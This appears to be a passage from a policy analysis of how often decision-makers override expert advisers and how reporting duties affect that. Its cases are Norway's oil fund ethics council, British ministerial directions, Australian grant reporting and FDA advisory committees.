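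The Bank never decided on some of the Council's recommendations. In 2025 the Council recommended excluding a cannabis producer, two makers of key components for nuclear weapons and a Colombian company, according to the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*. None of the four appears in the list of decisions published that year, and from November the Bank could no longer make such decisions. If it had rejected all four recommendations, its rate of departure from the Council's advice would be 17%.

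The ban on recommending engagement probably also inflates the rate, because it left the Council with two options and the Bank with three. A Council member who thought engagement was the best response to a company couldn't recommend it, so if the Bank then chose engagement, it would be counted as overriding a view the member didn't hold. If that explained all ten engagement cases, only seven real disagreements would remain, or 6%, but there's no evidence that it explains any of them.

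The count of 121 leaves out advice to revoke an exclusion or end observation. Over the same years, 20 companies had their exclusion revoked and 10 came off observation without being excluded. If the Bank followed the Council's advice in all 30 cases, its departure rate across both kinds of advice would be 11%.

### Conduct cases alone

The product criteria lower the departure rate. Whether a company makes cigarettes is a simple factual question, and the guidelines required the fund to exclude any company that did. The Council describes many of these exclusions as almost automatic. They are weak evidence of how willing the Bank was to accept advice it could reasonably have rejected.

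The standing list of excluded companies allows a rough estimate of the override rate in conduct cases. On 31 December 2025 it contained 39 companies under the product criteria on which the Council advised: 19 for tobacco, 14 for nuclear weapons, 4 for cannabis and 2 for cluster munitions. The fund excluded some of them before 2015. If it had excluded all 39 later, and if all 17 overrides concerned conduct, where the Bank had a real choice, there would be 82 conduct cases and the Bank would have overridden the Council in 21% of them. The true figure probably lies between 14% and 21%. It could be a little higher if the fund excluded some product companies after 2015 and has since readmitted them.

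A direct count of the 2025 decisions gives 13 conduct cases, excluding repeated entries, the tobacco case and one recommendation to end an observation. The Bank overrode the council's advice in two of them, or 15%. This is within the range, but 13 cases are very few, and six came from a single round of advice about Israel and the West Bank.

Another 65 companies were outside the fund at the end of 2025 because of coal. The Bank excluded them under a criterion that let it act without the Council, so they don't belong in an override rate. Counting them as cases where the Bank followed the Council's advice would give an override rate of 9%.

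A high threshold for giving advice keeps all these rates low. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in the period, and fewer than one in eight led to any of the decisions in the table. The Bank therefore mostly saw cases that had passed a long investigation. The published texts don't show whether the Council also held back recommendations that it expected the Bank to reject.

### Rio Tinto and South32

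In 2025 the Bank overrode the Council twice, both times on mining companies. The Council had recommended on 5 November 2024 that the fund exclude Rio Tinto and South32 over severe environmental damage. On 11 May 2025 the Bank published its decision to keep the shares and use its rights as an owner instead.

The guidelines let the Bank make that choice if it found that engagement was a suitable way to reduce the risk of further violations, or that it was more appropriate "for other reasons". The second ground would cover almost any override and is far looser than the test for American dam licences, which requires a conflict with the law.

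Company size doesn't explain the pattern of 2025. In September the Bank did exclude the French mining group Eramet over environmental damage and human rights, and the fund held only 134 million kroner of its shares. But in August it had excluded Caterpillar, in which the fund's stake was worth 24.4 billion kroner at the end of 2024.

Choosing engagement also changed who would check the results. When the Bank puts a company under observation, the Council keeps monitoring it and reports back, as it did in December 2025 on two companies with business in Myanmar. With Rio Tinto and South32, the Bank took over the follow-up, so it now judges whether its own decision to reject the advice is working.

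These were two of five decisions that the Bank published that day. It followed the Council's advice on the other three, excluding Mexico's state oil company and an Israeli fuel retailer and putting a Canadian bank under observation. A reader could see where the Bank had departed from the Council's advice from the dates and the advice and decision columns.

### The trouble came from advice the Bank followed

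On 2 July 2025 the Council recommended excluding Caterpillar from the fund. It found that Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers for widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property, that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this, and that deliveries were about to resume. The Bank agreed, and on 25 August it announced that the fund had divested from Caterpillar and several Israeli banks.

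GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* reports that the US State Department said it was "very troubled" and that a Republican senator suggested tariffs against Norway. Other Republicans wanted visa restrictions for the fund's managers, according to Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*.

Norwegian politicians then worried about what the Council might recommend next. In July, a UN rapporteur had criticised Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft over their business with Israel. The fund's shares in the three were worth $103 billion, more than 5% of its holdings and over forty times the $2.4 billion it had held in Caterpillar. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* reports that Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg told the Financial Times a pause was meant to avoid a forced sale of these companies. He argued that selling them would undermine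 the fund's purpose as a broad global investor. A Socialist Left member of parliament said that fear of President Trump's reaction had "without doubt" motivated the pause's supporters, which the government denies.

The override model in the previous section doesn't account for this kind of pressure, because in that model publicity leads to punishment only when a decision-maker rejects advice. In Norway, publicity also exposed the Bank to punishment for accepting it. Stoltenberg described the difficulty in Fouche's 2026 Reuters report, *La Norvège est confrontée à un dilemme concernant la transparence des désinvestissements*, saying that the fund has to publish a reason when it sells.

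In the model, an override is worthwhile when the gain g exceeds the expected loss pc. Now let d be the loss if the audience learns that the decision-maker followed the advice. An override is then worthwhile when g > p(c − d). More publicity still means fewer overrides as long as c is larger than d. If d is larger, the right-hand side is negative and publicity makes overrides more attractive. Whether a reporting duty protects safety or ethics advice therefore depends on who reads the reports and what they can do to the decision-maker. Norwegian campaigners could embarrass the Bank over Rio Tinto, while the US government could threaten Norway as a whole over Caterpillar.

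The Bank still followed the Council's advice on Caterpillar. Parliament, rather than the Bank, gave way, or at least changed course, by changing the procedure.

### Parliament stops the advice

On 4 November 2025 the governing Labour Party and the right-wing opposition voted for the pause, against most of Labour's usual allies. Parliament asked the government to arrange for the Council to pause its recommendations, and for the Bank to take no decisions under the guidelines, until Norway had a new ethical framework. *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Finansdepartementet, 2025), a letter from Norway's finance ministry to the Council and the Bank, contains the text of the request. The ministry issued interim rules three days after the vote.

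The wording of the criteria did not change. The Council still looks for companies that breach them and intends to use the same threshold, but it now sends the Bank a risk assessment without recommending exclusion or observation. The Bank may talk to the company, vote at its meetings, or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate, but it may not formally exclude the company.

The interim rules keep the risk assessments secret. The Council still publishes advice to readmit a company or end an observation, so the public can read new advice only when it favours a company.

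The vote was neither an override nor a bypass under the definitions used for the 14%. The Council had published no recommendation on Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, so there was none to reject. The rate for 2025 therefore looks ordinary, even though the vote was the biggest departure from the Council's role in its history.

### Lost publication or lost power?

In the eleven years before the pause, the Bank excluded an average of eight companies a year on the Council's advice. In the following year it excluded none and the fund made no ethics-based sales, according to an October 2026 Reuters story that MyJoyOnline published as *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

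Parliament had told the Bank not to take exclusion decisions, so exclusions would have fallen from eight to none even if the Council had published all its advice. The fall is therefore not evidence about the effect of publication.

Sales within the ordinary mandate are more informative, because the Bank was still free to make them. It made none on ethical grounds, perhaps because it finds unpublished assessments easier to set aside. It may equally have understood what parliament wanted, or preferred to start with dialogue. The number of assessments it received would help to choose between these explanations. The Council has disclosed that it sent one in December 2025, about an unnamed company with ties to West Bank settlements.

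A parliamentary committee with access to the files could check what the Bank did about each assessment since November 2025, which would be a rough measure but much better than counting sales. *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (Etikkrådet, 2026), the Council's plan for the year, describes the new assessments as similar in design to the old recommendations, so the two could be compared. The committee would still have to allow for the ban on exclusions, perhaps by comparing only the cases that the Bank would formerly have handled by engagement.

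The effect on the notice rate is much clearer. Under the old rules, the public learned of every override once the Bank had decided. Now the public can't learn that the Bank has set aside a particular warning unless someone leaks the information. This also hurts other investors, since hundreds of them use the fund's exclusions as a guide. An adviser at Fagforbundet, a Norwegian trade union, told Reuters that without the published reasoning they would find it very hard to learn from the fund's decisions.

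Norges Banks representantskap, the supervisory council that parliament appoints to oversee the Bank, asked why nobody had told it how much room the Bank apparently had to sell shares on grounds of risk and to act without advice from the Council on Ethics. The Bank replied that its changes after 1 August 2025 were within the existing limits, but accepted that it could have communicated more clearly. The Bank could already bypass the Council on Ethics through risk-based sales before the pause, but its supervisors learned the extent of this late.

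### What the Gjedrem commission proposed

The government gave the review to a nine-member commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, and the commission delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management*, on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from NHH, the business school where one of the members teaches, sets out the main proposals.

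The Council would remain independent and keep assessing the risk of serious ethical breaches, but it would permanently lose the right to recommend a measure. The Bank would choose the measure, generally trying engagement first, and could still exclude a company if engagement failed. The fund would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons.

The commission also wants to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons, if they are based in recognised nuclear-weapon states allied with Norway. This could bring back Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. The change in criteria would apply whoever made the final decision.

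The commission argues that other countries increasingly see ethical sales as political acts and may retaliate, as Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* reports. It also wants whoever chooses the measure to weigh the fund's duty to earn money for present and future generations against its duty to avoid serious wrongdoing. The commission's proposals would let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones, according to Tveitdal (2026) in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*.

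There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. The old guidelines required the Council to leave financial and political considerations out of its assessments. It could therefore have recommended selling $103 billion of technology shares without considering the cost, and the Bank would have had to accept the recommendation or publicly refuse it. Britain's safety regulator defends its advisory role in planning on similar grounds. Stoltenberg adds that ten companies now make up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares, so a single decision can matter far more than it used to.

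Brandtzæg rejected the proposals on 28 October in the business newspaper E24. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that he called them "a dramatic weakening of the fund's ethical compass" and said he would resign if the government adopted them. He said he would not stay while the Council became an advisory group "without any power".

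The Council never had formal power, since the Bank could always reject its advice. It had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because it knew more about the companies than the Bank did and the Bank usually accepted its conclusion. Under the proposals, the Council would keep its knowledge but would no longer be able to state a conclusion that readers could compare with the Bank's decision.

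The Bank can't override the Council if the Council doesn't recommend a measure. Had the proposed rules applied since 2015, the Bank could have made the same 121 decisions, including engagement with Rio Tinto and South32, and its override rate would have been zero. Much would then depend on what the fund published about companies it kept. A promise to explain exclusions doesn't cover companies that the Council considered an unacceptable risk but the Bank decided to hold, and those are the cases in which an outsider would most want to see the Council's assessment.

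Brandtzæg also argues that the old model kept politics out of exclusions, because an independent council applied published criteria consistently. The commission fears that foreign governments don't see it that way. The events of 2025 support the commission, since the State Department raised Caterpillar's exclusion with the Norwegian government even though the government hadn't made the decision. It is less obvious that moving the choice of measure to the central bank would help, because the Bank already had the final say on Caterpillar and the US still complained.

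Some civil society groups had wanted stricter rules. In October 2025 ForUM, a Norwegian network of environmental and development organisations, asked the Labour Party for a full review and strengthening of the framework (*Helhetlig gjennomgang og styrking av det etiske rammeverket for SPU*, 2025). ForUM complained of uneven assessments and high thresholds for exclusion, and thought the system was poorly suited to wars and crises.

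A rule making the Council's advice binding would have changed about three decisions every two years since 2015. Under such a rule, the Bank also could not have refused advice to sell the technology companies, so it is hard to imagine parliament agreeing to it.

Since the report came out, Amnesty International Norway has warned that the changes could weaken accountability. The Norwegian Red Cross objects mainly to investment in nuclear weapons, and the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance expects the fund's climate requirements to weaken in practice.

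The proposals now go to public consultation. The Finance Ministry expects to present new rules in the spring of 2027, and parliament will probably vote around mid-year. Brandtzæg says he will stay until the government has decided. Until parliament votes, the interim rules apply and the Council's warnings go to the Bank unpublished.

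## What happens when ministers must record that they spent public money against advice?

Norway's ethics council published its advice whatever the central bank decided. When British ministers spend public money against advice, there is a record only if the adviser asks for a written order. In Australia the record depends on the minister, who has to report the decision. The British and Australian advisers are civil servants and grant agencies rather than committees.

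### An order the adviser has to ask for

Every British government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's spending rulebook, sets four tests:

- **Regularity:** the spending has legal authority and fits the agreed budget.
- **Propriety:** it meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects.
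- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time.

If a minister's plan fails a test, the accounting officer first looks for a way to change the plan. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and say which test the plan fails. The officer must then carry out the order. The officer sends the papers to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the parliamentary committee that covers the department. The officer also publishes the request and the order online, unless the public interest requires secrecy.

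A direction protects the official, because the minister takes over responsibility for the spending. It doesn't make unlawful spending lawful.

### Kids Company

Kids Company was a charity for vulnerable young people in London and Bristol. Central government gave it at least £42 million between 2000 and 2015. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015) describes the same sequence in 2002, 2005, 2007, 2010, 2012 and 2014. As a grant neared its end, the charity lobbied for another. If officials resisted, it warned of redundancies and closures in letters to ministers and in the media. Ministers then asked officials to review the options, and officials awarded a grant.

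Officials had worried about the charity's cash flow since 2002, when they also noted that other organisations seemed to offer better value, but no official asked for a ministerial direction.

In April 2015 the Cabinet Office paid the charity Kids Company its full £4.3 million grant for the year to help with its cash flow. In June officials advised ministers against a further grant because the charity had not met earlier conditions and managed its money poorly. Richard Heaton, the department's top official, asked for a direction. Two ministers, Matthew Hancock and Oliver Letwin, ordered officials to pay £3 million, as BBC News' *How Kids Company 'bullied' ministers into funding them* reports. The Cabinet Office published the letters in July and paid the money on the 30th.

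On the same day, the police announced an investigation into allegations of abuse involving a children's charity. The trustees decided to close Kids Company because they no longer expected to secure enough income. On 3 August the Cabinet Office asked for £2.1 million back, and on 12 August the charity filed for insolvency. The National Audit Office opened its investigation in September (Foster, 2015, *National Audit Office to investigate Kids Company funding*) and published its findings at the end of October.

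The direction therefore did much to inform the public. Less than five months after Heaton's advice, anyone could read an official history of the charity's funding. The direction did not change the decision, and the charity's closure doesn't prove Heaton was right, since the police announcement came first.

Counting ministerial directions would give one override in seven rounds of funding. It is hard to say whether the other six were also overrides. Officials had voiced concerns, but they also accepted that the charity would collapse without the money, and the government thought it provided a valuable service. The share of overrides that became public could therefore be anywhere from one in seven to all.

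### Officials who don't ask

Other doubtful schemes besides Kids Company also went years without a direction. The National Audit Office's *Accountability for Taxpayers money summary* (2016) names two with clear value-for-money problems that never had one: a payment scheme for farmers and the health service's national IT programme. Brecknell's *Publish accounting officers' concerns on risky policies, say MPs* (2016) reports that the Public Accounts Committee complained of "too many examples" of officials leaving such schemes unchallenged.

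Asking for a direction has drawbacks for the official. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because civil servants saw doing so as bad for a career. The minister's displeasure is immediate, while the protection that a direction offers may matter only years later, if an auditor takes an interest.

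The possibility of a direction can change a minister's decision even if none is issued. An official may mention that possibility, and the minister may drop the plan to avoid publishing an order to spend against advice. The auditors accept that such conversations probably improved some decisions. A year without directions could therefore mean that ministers listened to advice or that officials did not object.

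The Treasury could help to separate these explanations, because it advises accounting officers to discuss a direction with it before they finalise the request. Nobody publishes a yearly count of those discussions and how many ended in a changed plan, a direction or neither, but it would be more informative than the number of directions alone.

The rulebook now requires one kind of notice that doesn't depend on a direction. For projects in the government's major projects portfolio, the accounting officer must assess the plan against the four tests at set stages and publish a summary, even if they would rather not confront the minister.

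### Did publication reduce the number of directions?

Before 2011 the government had no general duty to publish directions. Since then it has normally published them, which allows a rough comparison of the years before and after.

| Period | Directions | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two decades to early 2012 | 54 | No general duty to publish for most of the period |
| 2011 to 2014 | None published | Publication had become the norm |
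| 2018 | 7 | Some allowed spending ahead of Brexit laws |
| 2019 | 5 | Brexit preparations continued |
| 2020 | 19 | 14 concerned the pandemic |
| 2021 and 2022 together | About 7 | The pandemic receded |

Civil Service World, a magazine for British officials, collected the 54 earlier directions, an average of 2.7 a year. That figure may be too low because some directions from the early 1990s could be missing. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W* (1999), departments did not have to tell the Treasury about directions on value for money until December 1994.

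The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, contains no directions from 2011 to 2014. If directions had continued at random at an average of 2.7 a year, the chance of four years without one would have been about 1 in 50,000. The true chance was higher because directions come in clusters, with five in each of the election years 1992 and 2010, but luck is still a poor explanation for the gap.

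The gap could mean that publicity deters ministers from overriding advice. It could also mean that publicity deters officials from asking for a direction, because a published request embarrasses the minister more than a private one. The lack of directions on the farm payments and the health service's IT doesn't show which effect is at work, since most of the trouble with both came before 2011, when officials could ask privately but were still reluctant to.

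Whatever happened in those four years did not last. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, puts the average for the decade before 2020 at fewer than three directions a year, much the same as before they were published. Ministers were also willing to issue published directions when they had a strong enough reason. The count rose from five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, including seven from the business secretary, under the same presumption of publication. Ministers wanted to get money quickly to transport operators and struggling businesses, and officials couldn't vouch for schemes designed in days.

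Events can thus nearly quadruple the count in a year. When the normal level is two or three, even a rule that prevented a third of overrides would be hard to detect over a few years. These figures show that publication did not permanently stop directions, but they can't show whether it prevented some.

Durrant, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that the 2020 peak in directions would lead Parliament and the press to pay less attention to each one.

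### Directions that are not overrides, and directions nobody sees

Officials sometimes ask for a direction even when they agree with the minister. In April 2025 the owners of British Steel planned to shut its last blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which would have been hard or impossible to restart. Markson (2025), in *British Steel*, reports that the business department's top official, Gareth Davies, agreed that the government should take control. He asked for a direction because he had no time to gather evidence on cost and feasibility. In his letter to the minister, which the Department for Business and Trade published, he wrote that he was "not saying that the intervention is unfeasible or poor value for money".

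Many of the pandemic directions may have been of this kind, so counting all of them as overrides would exaggerate how often ministers rejected advice in 2020. In years when officials don't voice their objections, counting only directions understates it. Neither period has an override rate, because nobody counts the spending advice that ministers accepted.

The number of directions that stay secret is also unknown. When an MP asked the Treasury whether ministers had issued any confidential ones since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, replied that the government does not publish that information. The chairs of the relevant parliamentary committees and the auditor should still receive the papers, so their notice rate may be close to 100% for directions, while the public's is lower by an unknown amount. Ministers can also publish directions late. Durrant mentions some that they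 did not make public for many months, including those on the Garden Bridge, a planned crossing of the Thames, and on an adviser's dismissal.

### Australian ministers report on themselves

Australia tried a stronger rule before it settled on reporting. From December 2007, ministers had to hear from their department before deciding on a discretionary grant. If they wanted to approve a grant that officials had recommended rejecting, or one in their own electorate, they had to refer the decision to a group of ministers. The group never met, and the finance minister did its work during 2008. In January 2009 the government gave these decisions back to the individual ministers, who instead had to report them to the finance minister.

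Three years later, the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of Grant Reporting Obligations* examined how the reporting duty worked. The auditors read some 800 briefings to ministers, on about 220 grant programmes, from the eighteen months to June 2010. Over the first two years of the duty, ministers had reported 11 overrides of advice, equal to 0.05% of the grant proposals in those briefings.

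The rate was tiny partly because officials often gave the minister no clear advice to override. Fewer than 10% of the briefings explicitly recommended rejecting a grant. In one programme out of five, at least one briefing contained no clear recommendation. Some briefings listed similarly rated projects that together exceeded the budget, without saying which to fund, so the minister could choose any of them without having to report it. The auditors blamed poor briefing practice and did not say that officials were vague on purpose, but unclear advice reduces the number of reports whether or not it is deliberate.

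The duty also did not cover the more common kind of override, in which ministers refused proposals that officials had recommended for approval. These refusals made up 2.2% of the proposals. Since 11 grants were 0.05% of the total, the auditors must have covered about 22,000 proposals, so ministers made roughly 480 such refusals, or more than 40 for each override they reported.

Ministers failed to report even some decisions that the rule clearly covered. In the same eighteen months, they reported 54 grants in their own electorates, and the auditors found another 33 that they should have reported. The finance minister was therefore notified of at most 62% of these grants. If ministers reported overrides at the same rate, the true number of overrides would have been about 18 instead of 11.

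The finance minister took no action on any of the 11 reports, so ministers had little to fear from reporting an override. As the override model suggests, reports inform more than they deter when their audience is indifferent. But we can't tell from the audit how much the reporting duty deterred overrides, because nobody had counted them before the duty began.

### The sports grants

In 2018 the government set up the Community Sport Infrastructure programme to pay for changing rooms, floodlights and playing surfaces. Clubs and councils sent more than 2,050 applications to Sport Australia, the national sports agency, which assessed them against published criteria. Bridget McKenzie, the sports minister, chose the winners. The programme funded 684 projects over three rounds, at a cost of about $100 million.

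The Australian National Audit Office's *Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020) examined how the grants were awarded. MacroBusiness' *Scotty from Marketing taps Gaetjens to fudge sports rort* (2020), a hostile commentary, quotes the auditors' finding that Sport Australia had not recommended 73% of the projects funded in the third round (about 166 of 228). Electorates that the minister's office had marked as targets, many of them marginal seats, accounted for 36% of the money requested in the first round and 47% of the money awarded.

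In *Inquiry into Commonwealth Grants Administration*, Seth Purdie cites an audit figure that 61% of the grants approved over the whole programme would have been rejected on merit alone. That is about 417 grants. The government replied that none of the recipients had been assessed as ineligible.

The reporting rule did not apply to Sport Australia's grants because the Australian Government's *Commonwealth Grants Rules and Guidelines 2017* (2017) governed grants by ordinary departments and other "non-corporate" bodies, and Sport Australia is legally a separate corporation. The auditors also couldn't find any legal authority for the minister to approve the grants.

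Ministers overrode advice 166 times in one round of a sports programme where they didn't have to report it, while ministers who did have to report overrides disclosed 11 across the whole government in two years. This is weak evidence that ministers override more freely when they don't have to report it, because the Australian National Audit Office chose the sports programme after a complaint, while the 11 cases came from ministers' own reports. A fair comparison would need a similar audit of randomly chosen programmes under the rule.

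The rule might not have applied to many of the sports grants anyway. It covered projects that officials "recommended be rejected", which does not clearly include a club's project that scored 60 out of 100 and fell below the cutoff. If Sport Australia had sent the minister a ranked list without recommending any rejections, she could have funded the lower half without reporting anything.

The public learned of the overrides after a candidate for the governing party, who held no office, presented a bowling club with a cheque for its $127,373 grant. An opposition politician asked for an audit, and the auditors agreed, partly because the grant rules did not cover the programme.

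### Reports to Parliament since 2024

Legal commentators had already objected that having one minister report to another was a weak check. AUSPUBLAW's *The urgent need for Commonwealth grants reform* (2022) argued that ministers should report to Parliament. The government changed the rules in 2024, and Gallagher, the finance minister, cited the sports grants as one reason.

Ministers must now report an override to the finance minister as soon as practicable, and the finance minister passes the reports to Parliament every quarter. The override also goes on GrantConnect, the government's public grants website. The Department of Finance's *Briefing and reporting changes* sets out which decisions count.

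| Officials' advice | Minister's decision | Written reasons | Report to the finance minister and entry on GrantConnect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | Yes | No |
| No recommendation | Approve | Yes | Only in the minister's own electorate |

The new rules address part of the vagueness the auditors found. Officials must say which applications meet all, some or none of the criteria, and must recommend rejecting those that meet none. But an application that meets only some of the criteria can still reach the minister without a recommendation. Refusals of recommended grants, by far the larger group in the audit, are now noted in the file but still not reported.

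Outsiders can now learn of more overrides, because the reports used to go only to the finance minister. The effect on the number of overrides will be harder to measure. Clearer briefings turn some previously uncounted choices into reportable overrides, so the count could rise even if ministers behave exactly as before. A new audit could allow for this by applying the 2024 definitions to older briefings. A parliamentary committee has asked the auditors to consider a new audit, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Entity administration of the requirement to report grant overturns*. The last audit of this kind dates from 2011–12.

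### Refused research projects

When parliament created the Australian Research Council in 2001 to fund university research, the education minister kept the power to refuse any grant for any reason. Three ministers used it to block a total of 27 humanities and social science projects that the council had approved, calling them a waste of money, and a fourth blocked five projects on security grounds. Times Higher Education's *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds* (2026) gives both figures.

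The council had previously been the adviser, but a law that came into force on 1 July 2024 gave most final decisions to a new board there. The minister still approves some large research centres, but can block a grant only for reasons of security, defence or international relations. Each time the minister blocks a grant, they must tell parliament and give the intelligence committee a classified explanation.

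In May 2026 the education minister, Jason Clare, used the power for the first time and blocked 13 projects. That is about seven a year in the just under two years since the new law took effect. Under the old law, ministers blocked 32 projects in about 23 years, or 1.4 a year. Five of those 32 were security cases, as were all 13 of Clare's.

One would expect the opposite if reporting deterred refusals, but this is weak evidence against deterrence, because the government had become more worried about foreign interference in research over the same period and all 13 refusals came in a single announcement. The end of refusals on grounds of waste is not evidence that reporting deters them, because the law now forbids such refusals.

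The 13 refusals may not have been overrides. Times Higher Education reported that the board had intended to fund six of the projects. But Future Campus' *Clare Vetoes 13 ARC Grants* points out that the council did not say whether any of the 13 had passed its approval process. Clare also expects the council to warn him of security risks. If it did so here, he went against the academic assessment of a project but followed the council's security advice on it.

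Parliament and the public know how many projects Clare blocked, which funding schemes they came from and the general ground for blocking them, but not the projects, the universities or the risks. The Conversation's *The government has blocked funding to 13 research projects for security reasons*, by the security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro, reports similarly little disclosure about the five earlier security cases. His freedom of information request revealed only that they concerned lasers, communications and energy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a refusal was sound, and only the intelligence committee can make the minister uncomfortable about a particular case.

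The council has tightened its own security checks, and it expects universities not to submit risky projects. If the council drops a project during those checks, or a university never submits it, a minister does not have to refuse it and no report to parliament is required.

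## How often do government agencies overrule their expert safety panels?

Governments consult panels of outside experts on technical questions, such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Researchers have counted overrides most thoroughly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices.

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, made up mostly of doctors and scientists from outside the agency. The FDA decides when to call a meeting and what question the committee will vote on. The committee debates, almost always in public, and the FDA makes its decision weeks or months later. Unlike the Norwegian council's advice, an FDA committee's vote is public from the start, so companies, patients and investors have time to press for the outcome they want.

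### One override in five, or one in eight

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) breaks down the 83 overrides. In 62, the agency rejected something the committee had endorsed, usually a new product. In the other 21, it was more lenient than the committee.

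Those 21 cases matter most for safety. They make up less than 6% of the meetings, but 12 of them came from only 27 meetings about safety measures, such as a new label warning or a product's withdrawal. In those 12 cases, the FDA had not taken the measure within a year. Its override rate was 48% on safety measures and 20% on everything else. This evidence suggests that the agency was more willing to keep a doubtful product off the market than to act against one it had already allowed.

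A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), found a lower override rate of 12%. It compared 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The FDA had followed 262 of those votes. On safety measures, it had followed 23 of 26.

The override rate on safety measures fell from 48% to 12% between the two studies, probably in part because they used different time limits. Zhang and colleagues gave the FDA one year to act, while Daval and colleagues gave it until November 2022, more than twelve years after the oldest votes. A warning added three years late would count as an override in the first study but not in the second. The studies also cover different years, and the earlier one includes medical devices, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

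Of the 48 new products that the FDA turned down against a committee's advice in the earlier study, 29 later won approval. Counting those 29 as delays rather than overrides would lower the overall override rate from 22% to 14%. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports that almost half of the 62 decisions that were stricter than the committee's advice came in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than a tenth came in the last two years of the study.

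### Votes for and votes against

Figures from Daval and colleagues show that the override rate for new drugs depends on which way the committee voted and how long one waits after the vote.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Overridden one year later | Overridden by November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For approval | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

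(The last column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

One year after advisory committees voted, the FDA had overridden positive and negative votes about equally often. By 2022, it had approved nearly everything the committees supported and a third of what they opposed. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one.

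Many of the late approvals may not have been real disagreements. A company whose drug gets a negative vote can run another trial, and the new results might have changed the committee's mind too. The FDA took six drugs back to a committee after a negative vote, and all six got a positive vote the second time. But it usually approved such drugs without a second vote, so nobody knows what the committees would have thought of the new evidence.

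The FDA more clearly overruled its committee on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of a trial, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting. Brennan reports that Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor, criticised the decision because the drug's side effects had reportedly killed 8.9% of patients in an earlier trial. The override that hurt the agency's reputation most was probably its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a near-unanimous committee vote against it.

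Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from advice more often when the committee was divided. Media coverage made no measurable difference. But every vote in the study was public, so the study could only compare votes that got a lot of publicity with votes that got a little. The result therefore isn't good evidence that reporting duties are useless.

### The agency chooses what to ask

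The FDA consults its advisory committees less often than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from 59% to 6% over about a decade.

An agency's choice of which applications to refer to its committee can greatly change its override rate, even if its decisions stay the same. Suppose the agency has 50 applications to decide, 40 easy and 10 hard, and would disagree with the committee on three of the hard ones. Its override rate is 6% if it refers all 50, 30% if it refers only the hard ones, and zero if it refers everything except the three on which it expects to disagree.

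The actual rate stayed fairly steady while the number of meetings fell by more than half. There is therefore no sign that the FDA was mainly dropping easy cases, which would have raised the rate, or mainly avoiding arguments, which would have lowered it, though it could have been doing some of each. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice.

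In at least one case, an agency appears to have avoided consulting its committee. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised it without reconvening the committee. Statistics on committee meetings and overrides do not include this decision.

The wording of the question also matters. A committee asked whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial ends can answer yes without judging the drug unsafe or useless. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a good deal between meetings deciding the same thing.

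### Nine months without a drug panel

In 2025 the FDA came close to giving up advisory committee meetings. Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025) counts 38 meetings across all the agency's committees in 2024 and 11 in 2025 up to 6 November. In September the head of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he would like to stop holding votes on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work. After July the agency held no meeting on a drug application for nine months, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

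Over the same period, FDA leaders chose the speakers for "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that, according to officials, these panels fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and to meet in public. The FDA could therefore still hear from outside experts without meeting those requirements.

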